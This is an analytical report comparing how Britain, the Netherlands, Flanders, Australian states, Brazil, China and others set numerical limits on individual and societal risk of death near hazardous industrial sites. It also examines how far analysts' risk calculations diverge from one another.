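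Western Australia did use the figure of one in ten thousand a year, expressed as 100 in a million. It was a target for the total risk that surrounding plants could impose on people working at a neighbouring site on an industrial estate. The figure for homes was a hundred times lower, at one in a million.

Differences in what the rules are for explain part of the gap between Britain and Australia, but not the gap between Britain and the Netherlands. The Dutch and Australian rules are largely about where to put plants and houses, whereas HSE developed its upper limit to decide whether a plant may run at all. But the Dutch decree also covered plants that were already running. After the first three years, it allowed most existing homes to face a risk of at most one in 100,000 a year, and in general only until 2010. HSE's upper limit was ten times higher and had no end date.

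So on this evidence the upper edge of the common band is a British figure. (Australian dam engineers and the Dutch flood authorities have criteria of their own.)

### A floor in Britain, a ceiling in the Netherlands

The lower end of the band, one in a million, does appear in the Netherlands and in both Australian states with published texts, but it is used differently there. In HSE's general scheme it is the level at which regulatory concern begins, whereas the Dutch decree makes it an upper limit. An authority that finds a higher risk at a row of houses may not permit the new plant, however useful the plant or expensive further precautions would be.

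The regulators may still agree on one point, since all of them treat a risk of one in a million a year as needing little or no justification. They disagree about whether a company can justify a higher risk. HSE accepts a higher risk if the operator has already done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. New South Wales applies a looser test and accepts the benefits of the plant as a justification. The Dutch government accepted hardly any justification where homes were concerned, though it allowed extra time to comply.

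The schemes with two boundaries set them at different levels. Victoria's range, as usually quoted, runs from one in 10 million to one in 100,000, and the older Dutch range from one in 100 million to one in a million. In both, as in Britain, the upper boundary is a hundred times the lower one. But one in a million is the bottom of the British range, the middle of the Victorian range and the top of the Dutch range.

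The Australian guidelines also cover risks below one in a million a year. Planners in New South Wales are supposed to reduce the risk from a major hazard wherever practicable, whatever its level. Western Australia's Environmental Protection Authority required a risk assessment for any hazardous development likely to pose a risk of at least about a tenth of its criteria, which for homes meant about one in 10 million a year.

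Suppose a family living beside a chemical plant faces a yearly risk of death from it of one in 200,000. In Britain, the plant may keep running if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In New South Wales, the risk is five times the target for homes but below the level at which the department asks for a safety review. The authority in Western Australia would have wanted a programme to lower the risk or change the land use. Dutch authorities had to reduce the risk to one in a million by 2010, by changing the plant or moving the family, unless the minister had exempted the area.

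Now suppose a developer wants to build 20 houses, for about 50 people, on the plot next door, where the yearly chance of a dangerous dose is 8 in a million. HSE can only advise the council, but according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, the government told councils not to override that advice without "the most careful consideration". Under the rules the agency described in 2009, HSE would not have objected to the houses, because where the chance was between 1 and 10 in a million, it advised against housing only if more than 75 people would be exposed. A Dutch council could not have adopted a plan that allowed the houses unless somebody had arranged to cut the risk of death to one in a million within three years.

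## What do the international surveys show?

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency report behind the clearest claim of European agreement covers seven places, but only three set a figure for individual risk: Britain, the Netherlands and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. France grades accidents by frequency and severity and does not calculate anyone's yearly chance of death. Germany and Iceland rely on safety distances. Finland was drafting a law under which the probability of an accident would hardly count. Duijm's consensus on one in a million therefore covers three regulators, or four if Denmark is counted, since the agency says an earlier Danish study recommended the same figure for the most exposed neighbour.

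Later surveys looked at more countries and found more figures, partly because of where they looked.

### How the surveyors chose their regimes

Rose, Flamberg and colleagues (2016), in *General Knowledge*, searched the literature for an American working group on pipeline safety. They covered 16 countries and territories, several US agencies and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that regulates shipping. They also sent a questionnaire to about 100 pipeline operators, of whom 24 replied. Only nine had defined an intolerable level of risk, most often as a score on an index or a cell in a risk matrix, though one gas company used exactly the common band. The obstacles operators mentioned included a lack of historical data, legal worries and a shortage of expertise.

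Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories wrote the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) for a regulator that had to decide whether trains could carry liquefied natural gas. Their literature review left out qualitative criteria because the regulator needed a number to compare with calculated risks. That choice was sensible for the regulator, but it means the survey can't show how many countries manage without a number. A reader who sees only the charts may suppose that every careful regulator has one.

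The Sandia researchers also describe a European study of the transport of dangerous goods. The consultancy DNV GL contacted 232 experts, including representatives of the EU states, Norway, Switzerland and the industries concerned, and concluded that EU states did not manage this transport consistently. It proposed common criteria, but as guidelines rather than rigid rules.

### The range of figures

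Among regimes with a single limit, the Sandia researchers found figures as low as 1.5 in 100 million a year. The lowest figure probably reflects a limit on cancer risk rather than accidents, because it is close to the yearly equivalent of a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer limit, and the researchers' chart includes New Jersey's air pollution permits.

It is fairer to ask each regime the same thing: what is the highest yearly risk of death it allows for people at home near a new installation? The table answers this for 15 regimes, some from these surveys and some from the rules described earlier. A few entries need explaining:

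- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1 per cent to people's risk of prompt death in accidents. That risk was about 1 in 2,000 a year when the commission set the goal in 1983, so the goal comes to one in two million.
- Brazil's states set their own limits. São Paulo and Rio Grande do Sul have two boundaries for a new plant, at one in 100,000 and one in a million, while Rio de Janeiro has a single limit of one in a million.
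- IMO's guidelines give example figures for people ashore, which are ten times stricter at the upper boundary for new ships than for existing ones.
- The National Fire Protection Association's American standard for liquefied natural gas allows public areas where the risk is up to one in 20,000, but keeps schools, hospitals and jails out of places where it is above 3 in 10 million. (The Sandia researchers recommended the same two numbers for trains.)

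| Highest yearly risk for people at home near a new installation | Regimes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 million | US nuclear plants (a goal) |
| 1 in 1 million | Netherlands, Flanders, New South Wales, Western Australia, Rio de Janeiro, Denmark (recommended), US military explosives sites |
| 1 in 100,000 | Hong Kong, Victoria (as usually quoted), São Paulo, Rio Grande do Sul, IMO (new ships) |
| 1 in 20,000 | US liquefied natural gas standard |
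| 1 in 10,000 | Britain, HSE's general scheme |

Thirteen of the 15 figures are within a factor of ten of one in a million, and seven are exactly one in a million. Britain's is the furthest away. The agreement looks even closer using the lowest figure each regime gives for homes, which brings in HSE's broadly acceptable level and its equivalents in Brazil and at IMO. Eleven regimes then have exactly one in a million, and only the gas standard differs from it by more than a factor of ten.

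This count somewhat overstates the agreement. Nine of the 15 regimes come from Australia, Brazil and the United States, three from each. The regimes also weren't all developed independently, since Rose and colleagues report that most of the countries they reviewed had started from British and Dutch criteria.

The surveys show that one in ten thousand a year also appears outside Britain. São Paulo and Rio Grande do Sul use it as the upper boundary for pipelines, which is ten times their limit for new plants. IMO gives the same figure as an example for people ashore near existing ships, with one in a million as the broadly acceptable level. Together these match the British band, but IMO tells users to choose values that suit the case.

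Surveys can also make regimes look more alike than they are. Rose and colleagues list the three zones that HSE uses for new building near pipelines as "maximum tolerable" yearly risks of death. But these zones are advisory and refer to the risk of a dangerous dose rather than death. A reader who relied on the survey alone would conclude that Britain has several conflicting limits on the same risk.

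### Flanders, and China since 2019

Flanders sets three levels of location-based risk around major hazard sites. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, the risk should be below one in 100,000 a year beyond the site boundary, below one in a million in residential areas, and below one in 10 million at schools, hospitals and nursing homes. The same levels apply to new and existing sites, whereas the Dutch gave existing sites until 2010 to comply. If a site doesn't meet the Flemish levels, the authorities there can demand more safety measures, refuse its permit or shut part of it down.

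The Flemish rule also has gaps. It defines a residential area as more than five homes, so the one-in-a-million level doesn't protect an isolated farmhouse. It also doesn't count preschools or childcare centres as vulnerable places. Reiners reports that hydrogen and LPG filling stations have to meet the same figures at their boundary and at nearby homes. But a hydrogen station that fully follows the Flemish code of best techniques doesn't need a safety study, so nobody calculates the risk in routine cases.

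In the Netherlands, Flanders and Britain, planners apply the housing contour to groups of homes but not to isolated ones. Mark Schaerlaekens, an official in the Flemish environment department, takes this as evidence about what the figures mean. In *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use* (2025), he reasons that if a risk just above one in a million were really too much for a person to bear, planners would have to protect isolated homes too. He thinks they set strict levels because keeping houses away from a plant is usually easy and inexpensive. In his view, exceeding the level means that planners have missed an inexpensive chance to avoid a risk. That may be serious, but it does not make the place unacceptably dangerous.

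Low cost also explains HSE's stricter figures for new housing, but it is a weaker explanation for the Dutch decree, which covered existing homes too.

Schaerlaekens is also the most recent of these writers to compare policies across borders. He sees no consensus, finding "large variations" in how countries and sectors judge the same level of risk. He cites a report on water projects in which suggested levels for a risk too small to matter ranged from one in ten thousand to one in a billion a year. He argues, drawing on 1980s work on decision-making, that no single number can express acceptable risk for a whole society, because people choose between options and the risk they put up with depends on the alternatives. He gives no tally of regimes, though, and levels that vary widely across all sectors could still fall in a narrow range for chemical sites.

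China has also adopted numerical risk criteria. Its standard for hazardous chemical plants and stores took effect in March 2019, according to ChemRadar's *Risk criteria for hazardous chemicals production unit and storage installations* (2018), and covers choosing sites and planning the land around them. Standards of China's *GB 36894-2018* (2018) defines individual risk for a person who stays in one place for a long time without protection, much as the Dutch do. Swords describes the standard as one of three national standards that effectively have the force of technical regulations. Another of the three specifies how to calculate the risk.

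### Countries that use distances or grades

Most EU states had no settled method for planning around hazardous sites when a European working group first looked at the issue in 1996. In *Risk assessment in support to land-use planning in Europe*, Christou, Gyenes and Struckl (2011) sort the methods that did exist into four groups. Some countries set distances by type of substance, some map the effects of the worst credible accident, some calculate risk, and some combine a calculated frequency with a rougher judgement of harm. Britain, the Netherlands and Catalonia are among the places that calculate risk.

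Germany belongs to the first family. It aims for a plant to impose no risk beyond its fence if possible, by using the best available technology. It accepts that some accidents will cross the fence, so it also wants a distance between plants and homes. Rose and colleagues omit the "if possible" and wrongly write that Germany permits no risk outside the boundary.

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency explains how a German commission arrived at those distances in 2005. The commission assumed a standard accident, a leak through a hole of 490 square millimetres, the size left by a broken pipe 25 millimetres wide. It then calculated how far the harm would reach in average weather with a light wind. For a toxic gas, the edge of the zone is where almost anyone could breathe the air for an hour without permanent injury. The results fall into four classes, from 200 metres for substances such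 as ethylene oxide to 1,500 metres for chlorine. Planners who know the plant in detail can replace the standard distance with a calculation for that site, using a smaller hole if they can justify it.

This method doesn't use the frequency of the leak, although somebody had to decide to plan for a broken small pipe rather than a burst tank. If two plants handle the same chemical at the same distance from housing, but one leaks ten times as often as the other, the people beside it face ten times the individual risk. The standard German distance is the same for both. Germany's rule therefore can't be ranked as stricter or looser than one in a million a year, because the answer changes from plant to plant.

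Iceland also used fixed distances, based largely on fire protection. Homes and hospitals had to be 1,100 metres from a large explosives store, and busy roads 330 metres. The Finnish draft of 2007 was stricter on paper. No accident could cause permanent injury or stop people from escaping, and an operator could leave an accident out of the analysis only by showing that it could prevent the accident in every case. The Finns intended these rules for new building and new plants, not for judging existing sites.

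France changed its method after an explosion at a chemical plant in Toulouse in 2001, which killed 30 people by Christou and colleagues' count. France had based its planning on the worst credible accident, and it now considers frequency as well. Analysts put each accident into one of five frequency classes, the rarest being less than once in 100,000 years. They draw circles around the plant to show where the accident's effects on human life would be very serious, serious or significant, and where it would only break windows. For each point on the map, they take the worst possible effect, combine the frequency classes of all the accidents that could cause it, and use a matrix to find the point's hazard grade. Ten accidents in one class count as one in the next more frequent class. In the higher grades the state generally forbids new homes, and in the highest two it may buy out existing ones.

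Christou and colleagues say that methods like this were a response to doubts about the accuracy of calculated frequencies. A range for how often an accident happens, such as between once in 100,000 and once in a million years, is easier to defend than an exact figure, such as 3.64 in a million a year. Italy uses a similar method.

The French method can be stricter than a limit of one in a million. Suppose a plant could release a toxic cloud once in 200,000 years. The wind blows towards a certain plot of land one time in ten, and the cloud would then kill 5 per cent of the people there. The individual risk on the plot is one in 40 million a year, and a Dutch council could allow houses if no other accident added much to that risk. French planners ignore wind direction when they draw their circles, and they class a 5 per cent death rate as "very serious". Even if this is the only accident that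 could affect the plot, and it belongs to the rarest class, the matrix gives the plot a grade where new homes are generally forbidden. The exception is when the plant has enough safety barriers for the analysts to leave the accident out.

### The count with everyone included

Only three of the seven regimes in the Danish review have a figure, and all three use one in a million for ordinary housing in some way. Similarly, of the five countries that Europe's official collection of good practice describes in detail (Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands), only Britain and the Netherlands base their planning on calculated risk. None of these surveys covers every country, so the share of countries worldwide that use such figures is unknown, and new standards such as China's may be raising it.

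The countries without a figure don't contradict those that have one, but they don't support one in a million either. They may protect people as well or better, as the French example shows. The surveys suggest that a regulator that decides to put a number on individual risk for homes near a hazardous site will probably choose a maximum between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year. European governments disagreed openly about whether to use a number at all. After Toulouse, officials and experts met in Lille to compare their methods and found that the same kind of site could lead to different decisions in different countries. They recommended common principles, accident scenarios and data, but thought it "too early" for common limits on risk.

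## Does the same figure give the same protection?

Dutch councils and HSE both apply a figure of one in a million a year to proposals to build houses near a chemical plant. The Dutch figure is the chance of death for a person who stands outdoors all year, while HSE's is the chance that a resident receives a dangerous dose. Converting one into the other requires assumptions about the gas, the houses and the residents' habits.

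### One plant, three risks

Imagine a plant that stores a toxic gas, with a row of houses nearby. All the numbers here are invented:

- A dangerous cloud reaches the houses 10 times in a million years.
- Everybody outdoors then receives at least a dangerous dose, and 20 per cent of them die.
- A person indoors has a one in four chance of receiving a dangerous dose and is a tenth as likely to die as a person outdoors.
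- While at home, residents are indoors 90 per cent of the time. HSE's planning calculation assumes that they never leave home, but real residents are away for a third of the year.

The Dutch calculation leaves out shelter and absence, so the risk is 10 × 0.2, or 2 in a million a year. HSE's planning figure counts doses instead of deaths but allows for shelter, so it is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 3.3 in a million a year.

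HSE's general scheme needs a third calculation. *Confusion over Risk Criteria* (Nicholls and Smith, 2020) explains that analysts in Britain also allow for how much of the time a person is exposed. For a real resident this gives 10 × ⅔ × (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 0.25 in a million.

The middle column below shows these results. The other columns change only how deadly the cloud is.

| Yearly risk at the houses, in a million | 5% of people outdoors die | 20% die | 60% die |
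|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch location-based risk (death) | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| HSE planning figure (dangerous dose) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| HSE general scheme (death of a real resident) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

If 20 per cent die, the risk is twice the Dutch limit for homes. In Britain, HSE might advise against new houses there, depending on how many people would live in them. An HSE inspector judging the running plant would find the risk to the residents broadly acceptable.

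The Dutch figure is about eight times the British risk of death in every column, only because the British one allows for shelter and absence. At this plant, HSE's broadly acceptable level would be about 8 in a million by the Dutch measure. That widens the gap between the two countries, since HSE's general limits were already looser. The difference would be smaller for residents who rarely go out, and there could be none for an explosion, because walls can fall on the people inside.

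The planning figure stays the same however many people would die. It is stricter than the Dutch figure for a gas that injures many people but kills few, and looser for a gas that would kill about a third or more of those outdoors. So even when both rules use the same number, neither country is always more cautious.

### What the figure covers

HSE meant its criteria for the total risk from a facility, but Nicholls and Smith, who advise British companies on risk, say that engineers often apply them to a single accident. If a plant could have ten different accidents, each adding 0.9 in a million a year to a neighbour's risk, each would meet a limit of one in a million, although the total is 9 in a million. Some engineers have therefore proposed stricter targets for single accidents, assuming that about ten contribute to any one person's risk. The Dutch decree left a similar gap because it limited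 the risk from each site but not the combined risk from neighbouring sites.

*Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) found that some countries apply the same accident frequencies to all reactors, but as limits for new ones and objectives for existing ones. When an operating reactor does not meet its figure, regulators mostly look for the cause and a way to fix it rather than penalise the operator.

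Operators may also have duties when the risk is already below the figure. In Britain they do, and HSE's guidance for major hazard sites also expects them to review the risks periodically, in case new knowledge or techniques make further controls worthwhile. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that Dutch policy around 2000 applied a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable", even to negligible risks. Where inspectors enforce such a duty, people may be much safer than the figure requires.

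### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The invented plant had known accident frequencies, but for a real plant, an analyst has to estimate them. Lauridsen and colleagues reported on ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001 to find out how much these estimates vary. Seven teams from six countries, including HSE's major hazards unit and TNO, a Dutch research institute, analysed the same ammonia store. The store was real, but the organisers disguised it and changed its surroundings. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and facilities for loading ships and trucks.

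The teams received the same documents and could question the plant's staff. They also used the same definition of individual risk, close to the Dutch one, so differences between national definitions can't explain why their results differed.

The teams first disagreed about how often equipment would fail. For a break in one 10-inch pipe, the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest. Much of this gap came from misunderstandings. One team had analysed 10 metres of pipe and others 800 or 900, and the teams had different figures for how many hours a year the pipe was in use. Once the organisers had fixed these details, the highest estimate was six times the lowest.

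Other gaps were harder to close. For the arm that connects a truck to the store, estimates still ranged from one failure in about 480 years to one in nearly 7 million. The team with the highest failure rate had included trucks driving off too early and workers connecting the arm badly. There were no general data on either, so the team had to guess. For three other accidents, the highest estimate in the table by Lauridsen and colleagues is also more than 200 times the lowest, although they describe the remaining spread as a factor of roughly 10 to 100 for everything except the connecting arm.

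The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. For a pressurised tank bursting in calm weather, one team calculated that the gas would kill one per cent of people 570 metres away, while another put that distance at 3,800 metres. Some of the confusion was over the meaning of "catastrophic rupture". For the large refrigerated tank, some teams took it to mean that the whole contents escaped at once, others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that only part of the roof would fail.

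Six teams calculated risks, and the seventh counted the safety barriers that would have to fail. Five of the six produced comparable maps. The table shows how far from the plant each of these five teams drew two risk contours, averaged over all directions.

| Team | Distance to 1 in 100,000 a year | Distance to 1 in 1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 565 m | 1,325 m |
| 2 | 125 m | 925 m |
| 3 | 1,310 m | 1,676 m |
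| 4 | 545 m | 820 m |
| 5 | 530 m | 1,150 m |

At a house one kilometre away, teams 2 and 4 would have estimated a risk below one in a million a year, and the other three teams a risk above it. Team 3's estimate would have been above one in 100,000, more than ten times those of teams 2 and 4. The largest one-in-a-million zone covered about four times as much land as the smallest.

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency report cites this project for its warning that teams often differ by a factor of 100. That warning fits the accident frequencies better than the contours, because the distance to the one-in-a-million contour varied by a factor of two. The project may also exaggerate the disagreement in ordinary work, because the teams visited the plant only once and had limited help from its staff. But the analysts were experienced and knew that others would check their results.

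Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that differences between analysts can affect planning more than the choice between a risk-based method and one based on the worst effects of an accident. They identified the teams only by number, so the report doesn't show whether the British or the Dutch team was more cautious.

### Why the threshold cannot be exact

A regulator can apply a limit of one in a million only to a calculated risk. If five competent teams disagree about whether a house is above the limit, the result depends on which team the operator hired. Tightening the limit to 0.8 in a million would make little difference when the choice of team can change the calculated risk tenfold.

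Asking each team for its margin of error would not solve this. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which the teams' own margins were much narrower than the gaps between their estimates. Averaging the estimates would give a more stable answer, but they could all be wrong in the same direction, since teams often use the same old failure data.

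This matters less to a regulator that uses the figures as guidelines. An HSE inspector who knows that a risk is roughly one in 100,000 a year can still ask which precautions would be worth their cost. Dutch authorities had to decide whether a house was inside a line on a map, so a few metres could determine whether a development was legal.

### One manual and one program

*Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2001) compared five sets of tools available in the Netherlands on the same imaginary plant. The results differed by about a factor of ten. That was considerably less than in earlier exercises, and Ale and his colleagues thought further improvement would be difficult unless the government made the official handbooks legally binding.

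The government took that course in 2006, when it decided to write a strict manual and allow only one program, SAFETI-NL, a restricted version of commercial software from DNV. The program became a legal requirement in 2008. Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues reviewed the first five years in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (2013). They worked at RIVM, the public health institute that maintained the method, so they were partly judging their own work, but they drew on outside evaluations and reported many faults.

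The main benefit was uniformity. An official could load the consultant's input file into the same program and check the result. These checks sometimes showed that the inputs did not match the consultant's written report, often because of copying errors. Operators and authorities also had less to argue about.

The program, however, was easy to obtain. By 2010 about 190 organisations had a licence, which required one employee to take a four-day course. Consultants carried out only about 250 analyses a year nationwide. Many users had little practice and the quality of their work varied widely, so the authorities planned to leave approvals to a few groups of experts.

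Uniform results can also be inaccurate. The manual's failure frequencies came mostly from collections made in the 1980s, and the original data went back to the 1960s. The manual used one frequency for all types of pressure vessel, and an operator needed strong evidence to use a different one. A company that installed a better safety system might therefore make its neighbours safer without reducing its calculated risk. Users complained about this most when they had proposed the safety system to solve a planning problem.

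The method also remained very sensitive to small changes near the limit. It represented a storage tank by just three accidents, so the calculated risk could stay almost level over hundreds of metres, and a slightly higher failure frequency could then move the one-in-a-million line a long way out. Improving the program had also become awkward, because any update required a change in the law and could make existing houses or plants illegal. By 2013 the program was behind the commercial version.

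A software update can make a large difference. *Risk assessment of a liquid storage terminal* (2025), by Silva, Lima and colleagues, of the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, repeated a Dutch analysis of an imaginary fuel depot using the same method but version 9.0 of the software instead of 6.54. The one-in-a-million contour around the largest tank moved from about 160 metres to about 250, mainly because the new version predicted that a flash fire would spread further if the tank burst. If houses were forbidden inside the contour, the update would rule them out on well over twice as much land around that tank, with no change in the limit or the depot.

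They then applied São Paulo's method, which takes much from the Dutch one and also uses a contour of one in a million. The Brazilian method models crude oil as decane, a liquid that evaporates slowly. For one leak in calm weather, the same software gave a flash fire reaching 32 metres by the Brazilian method and 472 metres by the Dutch one. The Brazilian contour around the tank was therefore much smaller, so people could live much closer to the tank under the same risk limit.

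### Similar distances all the same

*Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) compared Britain and the Netherlands and found that, despite such differences in definition and calculation, the final results were "very similar", both in land use and in levels of risk. Ale found this surprising. He agreed that criteria with the same number "do not necessarily mean the same thing", since the two countries' laws and histories differ widely.

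He bases his conclusion on comparing how the two countries use risk calculations and criteria, taking account of their historical, legal and political context. He does not quantify "very similar" in the abstract. The two countries could also be broadly similar and still decide differently on particular plots, such as the one for 20 houses that HSE would have allowed and a Dutch council could not.

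Later comparisons of single plants support him. In *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches* (Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble, 2011), experts from Britain, France, the Netherlands and Wallonia in Belgium assessed the same imaginary LPG store. Their methods were very different, and some calculated deaths while others calculated damage to health, but they produced similar safety distances. RIVM and the French institute INERIS also found "considerable similarity" when they compared French and Dutch results for the fuel depot that the Petrobras team later used. These comparisons cover only two sites, both imaginary, and the risks from flammable substances may be easier to agree on than those from a drifting cloud of ammonia.

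Part of the explanation may be that the differences in definition offset each other. At the invented plant, counting injuries raised HSE's planning figure relative to the Dutch one, while allowing for shelter lowered it. The two results, 3.3 and 2 in a million, were closer than the differences in definition would suggest.

Two countries could also draw their lines at roughly the same distance even though one tolerates several times as much risk as the other. In ASSURANCE, the average distance was 615 metres for the one-in-100,000 contour and 1,179 metres for one in a million, so a tenfold reduction in risk took slightly less than twice the distance. The two later comparisons are of distances, so they support Ale's finding on levels of risk only indirectly.

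People living at the same distance may still have different legal protection. Gooijer and colleagues point out that the Netherlands and France treat the calculated distance as a limit, while Britain and Belgium use it as guidance.

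## Does the agreement extend to accidents that kill many people?

Regulators agree much less about societal risk than about individual risk, and they disagree most about the largest accidents. The Netherlands and Flanders both set the tolerable individual risk for ordinary housing at one in a million a year, but Flanders allows accidents that kill ten or more people to happen ten times as often. Hong Kong and Flanders have the same maximum frequency for accidents with ten deaths, but Hong Kong's is 100 times higher for accidents with 1,000 deaths.

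### How an F-N curve works

To draw an F-N curve, analysts use the same list of accidents as for individual risk, but estimate how many people each accident would kill. That depends on how many people are nearby as well as on the weather. Suppose 2,000 people live near an invented plant that could have three accidents:

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 3 | Once in 100,000 years |
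| Tank explosion | 20 | Once in 200,000 years |
| Toxic cloud | 300 | Once in 1 million years |

For each number of deaths N, the analysts calculate F by adding up the frequencies of all the accidents that kill at least N people. All three accidents kill three or more people, so F is 10 + 5 + 1, or 16 in a million years. Two kill 20 or more, so F drops to 6 in a million years, and only the cloud kills 300, so F drops to 1 in a million years. The curve steps down through these values and stops at 300 deaths.

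The regulator draws a criterion line on the same chart, and the plant fails if its curve rises above the line at any point. A plant can fail even when individual risks are low. The three accidents would kill an average of one person every 2,300 years, so the average neighbour's risk is about one in five million a year. A household with four times that risk would still be within the Dutch limit for homes.

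### What the slope expresses

Most criterion lines follow the formula

F = C / Nᵃ

where C is the frequency that the line would allow for accidents with one or more deaths, and a determines how quickly the line falls. The charts use logarithmic scales, on which the line is straight and has a slope of −a. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer.

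Hong Kong uses a slope of −1. It allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 10,000 years and accidents with 1,000 or more once in a million years. Multiplying frequency by deaths gives one death per thousand years in both cases. The Dutch line has a slope of −2, so the same multiplication gives one death per 10,000 years at 10 deaths and one per million years at 1,000. In effect, each death in the larger accident counts a hundred times as much as a death in the smaller one under the Dutch line.

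The Federal Railroad Administration report calls a slope of −1 "risk neutral", but also says that IMO recommends it to reflect a risk-averse attitude. "Neutral" seems the better word, because a slope of −1 gives every death roughly the same weight. Aversion to large accidents would require a steeper slope.

### The criteria

The table shows the highest frequency that each regime allows for accidents with at least 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. Some figures come from applying a published formula.

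| Regime | Slope | 10 deaths | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | −1 | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Britain, HSE's point extended | −1 (assumed) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hong Kong | −1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| US liquefied natural gas standard | −1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
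| Flanders | −2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Denmark (recommended), upper edge | −2 (assumed) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands, fixed sites | −2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Switzerland | −2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

HSE has published only one point, a 2001 proposal that an accident killing 50 or more people should be unacceptable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The table extends this point with a slope of −1 because the sample guidelines in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) include no extra aversion to accidents with many deaths. With a slope of −2, the British figure for 1,000 deaths would be one in 2 million years. O'Donnell, who worked at HSE, called the point "indicative" and wrote that Britain had no widely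 agreed criteria for societal risk, although its criteria for individual risk were well established.

The Danish recommendation has a grey zone where the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably achievable. For accidents that kill 10 people, this zone runs from one in a million to one in ten thousand a year. Its lower edge is one in ten thousand a year for a single death and falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths, reaching one in 10 billion a year at 1,000 deaths.

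Some of these maximums are firmer than others. The Federal Railroad Administration report lists the Dutch line as a limit, but the Danish Environmental Protection Agency describes it as a target that authorities must compare with the calculated risk when they decide on a permit. The Dutch limit for individual risk in homes is legally binding, so Dutch authorities have more discretion over the risk of accidents that kill many people than over individual risk in homes.

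The invented plant would meet the British and Hong Kong criteria, although its operator would still have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The toxic cloud would be about nine times as frequent as the Flemish criterion allows and 90 times as frequent as the Dutch target allows. The tank explosion would also exceed the Dutch target.

France has no F-N line, but it sorts accidents into a matrix by frequency and by how many people they would affect. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency report compares the boundaries between the matrix's regions with F-N lines. The boundary of the fully acceptable region has a slope of −2, and that of the unacceptable region has a slope of −1 for smaller accidents and −2 for the largest, so France is also extra averse to large accidents.

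### The range at 1,000 deaths

Under the Sandia researchers' formulas, the maximum frequency of accidents with 1,000 deaths ranges from once in 10,000 years to once in a billion years, a factor of 100,000. The highest figure is for British transport accidents affecting communities near roads, railways and ports. Without it, the figures in the table still range over a factor of 10,000. By contrast, 13 of the 15 individual-risk figures compared earlier for homes near new installations were within a factor of ten of one in a million.

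Several regimes also have a second, lower line, below which they treat societal risk as acceptable or negligible. At 1,000 deaths, this line is one in 10 million a year for British transport, one in 100 million for the American gas standard and one in 100 billion for Switzerland. A range from Hong Kong's one in a million to Switzerland's one in 100 billion would mix a maximum limit with a negligible level.

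Regimes that agree on individual risk can differ widely on societal risk. The Dutch, Flemish and Danish regimes have the same individual risk figure for homes, but at 1,000 deaths the Dutch F-N line is ten times stricter than the Flemish one, and the lower edge of the Danish grey zone is ten times stricter than the Dutch line. Conversely, Hong Kong and the American gas standard have the same F-N line, but the gas standard allows an individual risk five times higher in ordinary public areas.

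This is possible because a regulator cannot derive one criterion from the other. Location-based risk doesn't depend on how many people live nearby, and Duijm says in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency report that this prevents a good comparison between the two criteria. A regulator therefore has to make a second judgement, perhaps with less to guide it. The regulator can compare a neighbour's risk with ordinary death rates, but those rates don't show how often a town should expect to lose 1,000 people at once.

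### Per plant, per kilometre or per country

The lines also apply to different things. Switzerland applies its line to a plant or to 100 metres of road tunnel, while IMO's lines apply to a single ship and vary by ship type. For the transport of dangerous goods, the Dutch allow accidents with 1,000 deaths once in 100 million years per kilometre of route. That comes to once in 500,000 years for a 200-kilometre route, or 2,000 times the frequency they allow for a chemical plant.

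The Sandia researchers objected to this way of counting because a long route could pass while a shorter route with the same expected number of deaths failed. They also noted that the Dutch checked only the most dangerous kilometre. For trains carrying natural gas, they recommended applying a single risk limit to the whole route.

Chemical plants raise a similar problem, because a country may have many of them. Britain had about 1,400 major hazard sites in 2009. If every site barely met HSE's criterion, the country could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every four years. Most sites are evidently much safer than the criterion requires. O'Donnell reports that about 50 sites exceeded it, based on estimates that counted people harmed as well as people killed.

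HSE's advice on new building took no account of the people already living near a site. A proposal to house fifty people could therefore get the same advice whether the area was empty or crowded. After a public consultation in 2007, HSE began testing ways to include societal risk in its advice, using seven sites in three council areas. It expected most of the new advice to apply within twice the distance from a site at which councils already had to consult it.

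### Accidents with more than 1,000 deaths

Hong Kong's line stops at 1,000 deaths, and the Federal Railroad Administration report says Hong Kong regards any larger accident as unacceptable. Flanders has the same cut-off but doesn't count workers at the plant. Switzerland defines a negligible risk only up to 1,000 deaths, but its upper line continues to 10,000.

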